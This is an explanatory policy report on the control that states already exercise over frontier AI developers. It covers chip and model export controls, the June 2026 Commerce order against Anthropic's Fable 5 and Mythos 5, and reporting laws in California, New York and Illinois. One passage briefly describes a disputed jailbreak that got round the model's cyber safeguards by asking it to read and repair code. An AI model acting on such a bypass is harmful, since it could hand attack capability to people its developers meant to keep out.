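# How much control states already hold over frontier AI developers without a treaty

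## What it means for a state to control an AI developer

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Governments care what these companies do largely for reasons of national security: a model that writes good software may also be good at breaking into other people's. They can act on that worry in many ways, from export rules and defence contracts to a phone call from a minister. An international treaty on frontier AI would come on top of all this. How much it would add depends on how much control governments have already, and that is harder to settle than it sounds, because people use "control" for anything from a government contract to outright nationalisation. (A "state" in this sense is a national government, or the European Union where it acts like one. California is not one, though its legislature matters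 too.)

### Who the developers are and where they sit

"Frontier developers" usually means OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the think tank Center for American Progress. The article also counts Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft as building frontier models, along with DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. If the test is computing power, xAI, now part of SpaceX, also belongs on the list. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, places xAI among the five developers with the most computing power, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

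Every model at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Those data run only to December 2025, but a later test of one skill, cyberattack ability, points the same way. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent in the test, which was run by the British and American governments, while the top US models averaged 76.2. Britain has a partial claim on one of the leading developers, since Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind under both Britain and the United States.

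Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a looser count, which includes a few more countries. It lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Britain, France and Canada. Companies, rather than universities or public laboratories, made over 90 per cent of the total. A state that wants to steer frontier AI therefore has to steer companies.

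Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that, since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Epoch AI also found that five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power. OpenAI was then using the equivalent of about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, perhaps 10 to 15 per cent of all the AI computing power in operation, and much of Anthropic's was on an Amazon campus in Indiana. Epoch AI treats these estimates for single developers as tentative.

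When a developer rents its data centers, a government that cannot or would rather not act on the developer directly may be able to act on the company that owns them. Only the US government has jurisdiction over the leading developers, the companies they rent from and most of the data centers. The supply chain extends beyond US jurisdiction, however, because one company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI.

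### Control, and what it is not

A state controls a developer's decision when it can impose and enforce an outcome against the company's wishes. The definition covers individual decisions rather than whole companies because a government may be able to keep a model off the market but have no say in what the company trains next. A state can also have control without using it. If a ministry can block any launch, and every developer knows it, the ministry controls launches even in years when it blocks none.

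Influence is weaker than control. A government that offers tax relief to developers who test their models gives them a reason to test, but they can still refuse and forgo the relief. The boundary is unclear because enough influence becomes control, and where a given case falls depends mostly on how much refusing would harm the developer.

Regulation means rules, normally published in advance, that apply to every company of a certain kind. Some regulation gives the state control, for example by letting officials refuse a licence, but a lot of it doesn't. A duty to publish a safety policy, for instance, can leave the company to decide what goes in it. A state can also have control with hardly any regulation. In June 2026, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described the Trump administration as shaping the industry through interventions in individual companies, outside formal rulemaking and with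 few published standards.

Ownership is also different from control. A ministry with a tenth of a developer's shares and no seat on the board may control nothing, while a ministry with no shares may control a good deal if it can refuse export licences. For this reason, *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a 2026 essay in The Cairo Review, complains that the word "nationalization" can hide as much as it explains.

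### Formal authority and practical leverage

A state can control an AI developer through law or through the developer's dependence on the state. Formal authority is a power that a law gives to a named official or body and that a court would enforce. Practical leverage is the ability to get a company to comply, whether or not the law requires it, because refusing would harm the company too much.

To illustrate formal authority, suppose a country's parliament passes an act that lets the trade minister delay any new AI model by 60 days. A developer called Northlight announces a launch, and the minister orders a delay. Northlight thinks the order is foolish and launches anyway, so a judge fines the company and orders the model offline. The minister can rely on the act and the courts, without any other leverage over Northlight.

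As an invented example of practical leverage, suppose an official in the country next door, which has no such act, calls a developer named Tern and asks it to wait 60 days. Tern's lawyers confirm that it may ignore the request. But the official's department accounts for a fifth of Tern's revenue, and next month it will decide whether Tern's new data centre gets a connection to the power grid. Tern waits, and no judge will review the request because there is no order to challenge.

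In practice, formal powers and informal requests reinforce each other. When a government uses a formal power on one company, other companies see what could happen if they refuse a request. The Center for American Progress sees this effect in the events of June 2026, when the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and, two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to limit a launch because the government had asked. That interpretation is plausible, but it rests on an inference about OpenAI's motive. OpenAI acknowledged the request and did not cite the controls on Anthropic as a reason for complying.

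### Six things a state might control

Whether a state controls an AI developer is too broad a question to answer, because the state might control some of the following and not others.

- **Training**: whether a company may start a large training run, how large, and under what security.
- **Use inside the company**: what a developer does with a finished model before selling it, or instead of selling it. It can put such a model to work on its own research without any outsider having access.
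- **Public release**: whether and when the general public may use a model, and whether the developer may post its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download.
- **Access by particular customers**: whether a given foreign firm, foreign government or group of users may have a model that others already use.
- **Government use**: whether ministries and armed forces may use a model, and on whose terms. Here the state is a customer, and it may be the company that wants limits. The US Defense Department and Anthropic fell out over military use in early 2026.
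- **Ownership**: who holds the shares, the votes and the seats on the board.

A state that can only block release cannot stop a company from training stronger models and using them internally. Once a developer has posted a model's weights without restrictions, anyone can copy them and pass them on, so a later order about particular customers achieves very little. Internal use is probably the hardest of the six to see from outside. A large training run is easier to detect because it needs a large building and a lot of electricity.

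### Four questions for every lever

A lever is any means by which a government can change what a developer does, whether or not a law provides for it. Levers as unlike as a subpoena and a hint over lunch are comparable if one puts the same questions to each:

1. Who may use it?
2. Which of the six things does it reach?
3. What does refusal cost the company?
4. Can a court review it?

In Northlight's case, the trade minister holds the power, it covers public release, refusal brings a fine and a forced withdrawal, and a court can review the decision. The answers are less clear for Tern. Anyone in the department could have made the call, and could just as easily have asked about training or a customer. Refusing might have cost Tern a fifth of its revenue, or nothing if the official was bluffing, and a court would have had little to review.

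So a state can control more through leverage than through authority, but leverage is less reliable because it depends on what the company needs in a given year and who holds office. On the fourth question, a right to go to court is less useful when the ruling comes after the model is out of date.

### Two claims about a treaty

One view is that a treaty on frontier AI would only formalise power that states already have, since governments can already stop a launch, and perhaps a training run, if they object strongly enough. The rival view is that companies still make the most important decisions, above all about what to train, and that a treaty would transfer those decisions to states.

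Treaties usually bind states directly and companies only indirectly. Each state makes a promise to the others, then passes an implementing law that makes the promise binding on companies and people in its territory. The two views can be tested by comparing this law with the powers the state already had for each of the six things. For training, the first view is right if officials could already halt a training run with a letter, and the second is right if they can do so only because of the new law.

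The answer could easily differ among the six, and it could differ between countries. The US government, which has frontier developers in its territory, is in a very different position from a government that has none.

Practical leverage makes the comparison harder. Suppose a treaty led Tern's country to pass an act like Northlight's. The same official might get the same 60 days as before, but Tern could now go to court, and the official's successor would inherit a power that does not depend on Tern's electricity. Much of the disagreement is about whether such a change "only" formalises the control a state already has.

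### The surveys of 2024

Two groups listed the US government's means of controlling AI developers in the summer of 2024, while President Biden's executive order on AI was still in force. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), from the Institute for Law & AI, examines how far the government could go without a new statute. It concludes, in short, that existing authorities would not meet the paper's demanding standard, which is a full system for tracking and licensing AI hardware and the creation of frontier models, and for licensing the spread of those models.

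Bullock and colleagues ranked eleven groups of powers by usefulness. They put the Defense Production Act first, a 1950 law that the Biden administration was already using to make developers report on training and safety tests. Export controls came next, followed by emergency powers, conditions on federal money and consumer protection law, with the screening of foreign investors lower. They described in words roughly how likely the powers were to be used, but declined to estimate how any would fare in court because too much would depend on how officials used it.

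A month later, *Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024), from the research group Convergence Analysis, offered more of a forecast. Cheng and Katzke argued that the US government would use one lever after another as security worries grew, rather than take over the developers all at once in the style of the Manhattan Project, and would turn to full ownership only as a last resort. They listed thirteen sets of levers, from reporting duties to a complete buyout. Readers objected that ordinary oversight hardly counts as nationalisation, even soft nationalisation, and Cheng and Katzke agreed that the label fits the milder levers badly.

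Events in 2026 confirmed a fair amount of this. Bullock and colleagues had rated new uses of export controls as likely in the near future, and had asked whether the Commerce Department could forbid a developer to release a dangerous model. They had also noted that the department can immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did with Nvidia in August 2022. In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter that led Anthropic to take down Fable and Mythos, as Axios reported. Cheng and Katzke were right that the government would act piecemeal, and about its motive, which was security and in particular hacking ability. If anything, they expected action too late, since their illustrative scenarios had export controls on AI research arriving in late 2029.

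The two surveys' other expectations were less accurate. The Defense Production Act had headed the list because of a reporting scheme that ended when President Trump repealed Biden's order. Neither survey listed the supply-chain risk designation, a finding that a supplier endangers defence systems, which the Defense Department has fought in court to apply to Anthropic. Neither emphasized simple government requests, either. Bullock and colleagues came closest, suggesting that developers might build a "voluntary pseudo-licensing regime" among themselves, with the president's approval and protection from antitrust suits. Instead, the pressure came from the government, and both the Center for American Progress and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI, call it de facto licensing.

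Cheng and Katzke predicted that the United States would not slow frontier development without an agreement that included China. In June 2026, with no such agreement, the US government forced two of the best American models off the market. The forecast is still hard to judge, because the order restricted release and access but left Anthropic free to train. If "development" means training, the forecast holds. The "no" from Bullock and colleagues also mostly holds, because officials found a way to hold back particular models, which is well short of a system for licensing their creation.

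## Export controls on chips and on the models themselves

An export control prohibits sending an item abroad, or providing it to a foreigner, without a government licence. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used one to take two of Anthropic's models off the market. This was an odd use of export controls because Congress designed them mainly for things that cross borders, and a model that runs in an American data centre and answers questions over the internet doesn't obviously do so. Chips are the older and better-established case, since shipping them abroad is clearly an export.

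### How the licensing system works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers US export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. For any item under US jurisdiction, the Act covers exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. BIS can change its rules without the advance notice and public comment required of most federal agencies, as its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) explains.

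The Export Administration Regulations set out the detailed rules, including a list of controlled items, each with a code. An item's code, destination, recipient and intended use determine whether the exporter needs a licence. Exporters that need one apply to BIS, and the State, Defense and Energy departments also review the application. BIS often announces beforehand how it will treat a class of applications. Under a "presumption of denial", nearly all applications fail, so the licence requirement works as a ban. Under "case-by-case review", officials can approve or refuse each application, which gives them bargaining power.

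US law treats sharing controlled source code or "technology" with a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. For example, a company in San Francisco that shows controlled source code to a Brazilian engineer on a work visa has exported it to Brazil. The rule does not apply to permanent residents.

Commerce can impose a licence requirement on a single company at once, without a public rule, by sending it an is-informed letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce usually writes to a maker of chips or chipmaking equipment about particular customers who may be involved in weapons work, keeps the letter private, and often follows it with a public restriction. Nvidia received such a letter in August 2022, and the public chip rule came out that October.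 Letters also skip some of the internal checks on licences. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that they need no formal sign-off from State, Defense and Energy.

If a company wilfully violates the Act by ignoring such a letter, the people responsible can face up to 20 years in prison, and Commerce can fine the company or bar it from exporting. Challenging the letter in court is also difficult, because the Act exempts export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, under which companies usually sue federal agencies. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their authority under export-control law or violated the Constitution, but such a case is usually harder to win.

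### What the chip rules control

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first broad controls on advanced computing chips on 7 October 2022 and updated them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). They are meant to limit the computing power that companies headquartered in China can get for frontier AI, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the latest rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The controls bind whoever ships the chips, and they affect developers indirectly by restricting what they can buy or rent and where. Chips made outside the United States can also fall under US jurisdiction if they are made with US technology, as some of TSMC's are in Taiwan.

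A Chinese developer can buy advanced chips only if the seller gets a licence. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security made licences easier to get for some chips by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Under the conditions in the Federal Register, a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to customers for use in the United States, and the buyer must screen its own customers so that barred parties can't use the chips remotely. Nvidia's H200 chips qualify for this treatment, and its Blackwell chips are a generation ahead of them (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). However, Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s.

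A Chinese company can't avoid the licence requirement by setting up a subsidiary in another country, because since November 2023 the requirement has depended on where the parent company is headquartered. The collapse of a later Biden-era rule put this in some doubt until BIS confirmed it on 31 May 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

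Chinese developers could more easily rent restricted chips and train on them in somebody else's data centre, without importing any. Representative Josh Gottheimer complained in June 2026 that adversaries could rent what they couldn't buy, as IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reported. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, targets this practice. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that they know will supply "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

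"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of a chip's computing power, added up across all data centres that work as one system. Nvidia's H100 rates a little under 16,000, so roughly 760 of them reach the limit. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using more than 2,000 times the limit.

Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold got 90 days to obtain a licence, a period that ends on 17 February 2027. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about these older arrangements are open to challenge. The threat may work anyway, because an operator that hopes to buy the next generation of Nvidia chips has a strong reason to avoid antagonising the office that licenses them.

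The November rule also affects where companies can build data centres. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence, because BIS sees a higher risk that they will be diverted elsewhere. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. A Malaysian cloud company therefore generally needs US permission to get chips for a data centre in Malaysia, while an American company can keep building there under the exemption.

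The chip rules give the US government a good deal of power over training by Chinese developers, but almost none over training that American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic do at home. A developer that buys chips in Texas for a data centre in Texas exports nothing, so it needs no export licence however large its training run. Even the power over Chinese developers is incomplete. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers take computers with Nvidia chips into China. BIS asked Congress for more than double its enforcement budget in 2026, but as of July it had not added a company to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

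Congress may soon take some of these decisions away from the Commerce Department. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a set of chip bills to the annual defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). One bill would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, Faisal reported. Another would make Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring for chips sent abroad, and a third covers the machines that make chips. None of the bills had become law as of 4 December.

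In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which combined a worldwide licensing scheme for chips with a control on the weights of certain advanced models. The rule added an entry for these weights to the list of controlled items, but did not cover weights that a developer had already published. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, and never enforced it, but BIS formally deleted the entry only in November 2026. The entry was therefore still in the regulations when Commerce moved against Anthropic in June 2026, though Commerce relied on other provisions.

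### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* explains that Fable is Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, with several layers of safeguards added. Anthropic had released Mythos itself only to selected users. A week before Fable's launch, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary scheme for testing such models before release.

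At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on the company needed a licence to let any foreign national, including its own employees, use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. *The Wrong Lever*, in the commentator's newsletter adakonig, put the notice at 90 minutes. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the letter but no deadline.

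The order was about foreigners, but The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, including American customers. Its other models stayed available.

The trigger was apparently a tip from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, an Amazon researcher had found a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards), and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's role when a member of Congress asked about it in July. Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

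The severity of the jailbreak is still disputed. Three days after the letter, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) set out the rival accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the jailbreak amounted to a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read some code and repair it. It also said that the flaws found this way were minor and already known, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them too. Both sides had an obvious interest in their version. Kessler's testimony a month later added little, except that a different part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was responsible for the technical assessment.

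*The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the move "baffling". The same administration had loosened chip exports to China, yet it was now shutting out close allies, many of whom already relied on Mythos for their cybersecurity. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) also points out that Commerce acted before the new tests could have existed, even though the executive order gave it only a consultative role in designing them.

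On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick sent a second one. It let "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again without a licence, and Anthropic's own foreign employees too. The partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The public still could not use Fable 5. (OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 the same day, at the government's request.)

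Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days by Rasser's count (*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, 2026). Anthropic announced that it would give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release and assign research teams to the work. It also planned to agree with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Lutnick said that the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, so the company seems to have made these commitments in return for the lifting of the controls.

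### Is access to a model an export?

Bloomberg published the first letter on 16 June, revealing the two provisions Commerce cited as its legal grounds. Under 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), part of the regulations, BIS can tell a company that it needs a licence for an item because of an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Under 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Act itself, Commerce can put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

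The order is lawful only if a model is an item that the regulations cover, letting someone query it counts as exporting or "releasing" it, and one of the two provisions extends to every foreigner in the world. Commerce has a decent argument for the first condition but much weaker arguments for the other two.

Rozenshtein calls model weights the cleanest fit for export control, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* agrees that giving someone the weights is probably a release of technology. But Lutnick's letter named the models themselves, which would be a first, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The regulations define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify that item.

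Anthropic might have had a defence here, because the regulations do not apply to software already in wide circulation. The Harvard essay considers this defence plausible. But it is difficult to reconcile with Anthropic's best argument on the next point, which is that the public has only ever received answers from Fable, and never Fable itself. If so, it is hard to say that the software was in circulation.

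The next question is whether a query releases the model. A user who sends a prompt gets a reply but never receives the weights, architecture or source code. BIS had considered similar services in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, and took the view that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies relied widely on those opinions, which were still on the BIS website when Mayer Brown wrote about the case. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release either, because it doesn't reveal anything.

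Commerce's most natural reply is to point to distillation, which means sending a model many questions and training a new model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that DeepSeek and other foreign developers do this to its models. If a competitor can rebuild a model's abilities from enough answers, then selling those answers amounts to gradually handing over the model.

The Harvard essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and a computer runs a translated version, called object code, that people can barely read. With a lot of work, an engineer can recover something like the source from the object code. The deemed-export rule nevertheless leaves object code out, so the mere chance of laborious extraction evidently does not amount to a release. This argument works well for foreigners inside the United States but less well for users abroad, because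 sending object code out of the country is an ordinary export, to which the deemed-export rule does not apply. For those users, Anthropic's case has to rest on the older opinions about remote access.

Rozenshtein has a cleverer argument for the government, based on the model's outputs. The regulations count as technology any information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and certain equipment and software for cyberattacks could be such items. If Fable writes a working attack for someone abroad, the text of that attack is arguably technology, and the user has clearly received it. This argument doesn't depend on whether the model itself has been released.

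But this theory justifies a much narrower order, because it covers only dangerous answers, and most of what people ask a model for is nowhere near dangerous. Rozenshtein accepts that to justify a ban on all access, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters could do this. The Harvard essay adds that the letter did not mention outputs, and that an answer nobody has asked for yet is at most potential access, which BIS has said does not count as a release.

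The order also reaches beyond the particular countries that the military-intelligence rule covers. Canada is not one of them, yet a Canadian lawyer lost access along with everyone else. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide requirement on this ground unprecedented. Commerce could argue that only a total ban would keep out spies who hide their nationality, but the same reasoning would turn any rule about particular countries into a worldwide rule.

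The provision on emerging technologies fits the order better. It has no list of countries, and it expressly allows Commerce to act by informing a single person that a licence is required. But it applies to technologies that an interagency process has identified as emerging or foundational, and neither Mayer Brown nor the Harvard essay mentions such a finding for Fable or Mythos.

The obvious alternative statute is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most US sanctions, which covers "transactions" and not just exports. The Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But the Act bars controls on "informational materials", a term that might well include a model's answers, and the Harvard essay considers this route even shakier than the one Commerce took.

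Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was plausible on its face, but that was the day before the letter came out. Commerce could probably have defended a control on the weights, and perhaps one on dangerous outputs, but the letter's text shows that the order it issued was far broader than either.

### The lawsuit and the bill

No judge has ruled on any of this. The only challenge these analyses discuss came from Legion LegalTech, a customer that makes legal software and has employees in Canada. It filed Legion LegalTech v. United States, No. 1:26-cv-02225, in the federal court in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to throw out the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion called Fable integral to its platform and argued that the government had exceeded both the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency-powers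 statute. The models were available again a week later. Legion then dropped the suit, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. The case therefore set no precedent, and Commerce could still send the same letter to another developer.

Congress hasn't settled the question either. The Remote Access Security Act would extend the 2018 Act to remote access, defined as a foreign person's access, over a network, to an item under US jurisdiction. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, as The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* records, and the Senate sent it to the Banking Committee. It had not become law by early December, although the chip measures being added to the defence bill included language against Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centres.

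Critics of the June order emphasize this bill, arguing that the House would not have voted to give Commerce power over remote access if Commerce already had it. The Senate sponsors seem to agree, since the Office of Senator Dave McCormick (2025) said that the 2018 Act "does not explicitly address" remote access. That supports the critics somewhat, but a bill that has passed one chamber is weak evidence of what an older statute means, and Congress sometimes legislates just to remove a doubt.

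BIS's own rule of November 2026 is better evidence. To stop Chinese companies from renting chips, BIS required a licence for shipping chips to the data centre or changing what the data centre does with them, rather than declaring that renting is an export. If BIS were confident that remote use is itself an export, it could have written a much simpler rule.

Even if the Remote Access Security Act passed, Commerce would not automatically control access to every model. The Act would bring remote access under export controls, but Commerce would still have to show that the model is a controlled item, and BIS has just deleted the only entry on its list that covered model weights. BIS could write a new entry. Mayer Brown suggests using BIS's temporary category for technologies not yet on the list and publishing technical thresholds, so that developers would at least know which capabilities concern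 the government.

### Why Anthropic complied

Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same evening, for good reasons. Its staff could have faced penalties for a violation long before a court decided who was right. The company was also already in a dispute with the government over its exclusion from defence work, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public, which Bove thought open hostility could hinder.

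The order disrupted Anthropic's internal work more than a ban on sales would have. For two weeks its foreign researchers could not work with its best models, and Rozenshtein pointed out that some of those researchers might be needed to fix the jailbreak. Yet the order did not restrict training, and American employees could still use the models internally. The order worked only because Anthropic had kept the weights on its own servers.

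At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the administration was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies. Representative Ami Bera praised Anthropic's cooperation but asked whether the government had the authority to make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that, after the episode, any developer tempted to skip the executive order's voluntary testing scheme knows that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict its models, S&P Global reported.

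## Legal duties to report and disclose

Commerce moved against Fable after a tip from one of Anthropic's investors. A reporting duty is a more dependable source of information because it requires a company to give certain facts to an authority or the public by a deadline. A developer that has filed its report can go ahead even if officials strongly disapprove, whereas a duty to get permission would make it wait until an official agrees.

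Reports still matter because officials can't use their other powers on something they don't know about. If Anthropic had kept Fable for its own researchers, Commerce could hardly have written a letter about it without learning that it existed. Results from a developer's own tests would also give a judge more evidence than rival accounts of a jailbreak. But a report achieves little unless someone competent reads it and their agency either has the power to act or passes it to one that does.

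### The Biden order of 2023

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required the Commerce Department to demand reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies had to describe their training runs, their security, who held the model's weights, and how the model performed in tests designed to provoke dangerous behaviour. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

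At typical efficiency, 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about three months to perform 10²⁶ operations. All the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could have performed them in under two days, so the 10²⁶ threshold is no longer especially high.

Congress had passed no law on the subject, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry. Commerce ran a trial survey in 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. The rule would have required companies to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security every quarter about any training run above the threshold that was under way or due to start within six months. Companies would have had 30 days to answer the bureau's follow-up questions. The Biden administration left office without making the rule final.

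President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He didn't need a vote in Congress to end the reporting scheme because it depended on an earlier president's instruction. A final rule would probably have lasted a little longer, since officials would have had to repeal it separately. The Defense Production Act didn't change, and a later president could try to use it the same way.

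### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that require developers to report. All three use the Biden order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but also count the computation used in any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply only to "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Unlike Commerce's proposed rule, none of the laws requires a developer to announce a particular training run in advance.

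California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and what it does if so. A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without human supervision, or escapes control.

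The developer must then comply with its own framework. This makes a voluntary promise enforceable in court, but the company still writes the framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Its lawyers may well conclude that a vague framework is safer than a strict one. New York's law requires a description "in detail", which should reduce the vagueness slightly.

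When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Every three months, they must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Governments rarely get such information about internal use, but it is limited because each company does its own assessment and can propose another "reasonable schedule" for sending the summaries.

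New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. Most of the text follows California's. The main addition, set out in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the office's costs. Developers must renew the statement, which names their owners and contacts, at least every two years.

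The section gives the office no grounds for refusing a developer that files the required information and pays, so the requirement does not work as a licence. The specific penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, a negligible amount for a large developer. The office's power could grow, however, because it can write rules that require further reporting or publication.

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, and it too takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first US law to make large developers hire outside auditors. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the bill in its engrossed form (before final passage), sets out the audit rules. The auditor may have no financial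 stake in the developer and gets access to unredacted documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including its own framework, but does not judge the framework's quality.

The main differences are below. The Illinois reporting deadline and the later start for its frameworks come from the engrossed bill.

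| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
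| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Registration | No | Yes | Yes |

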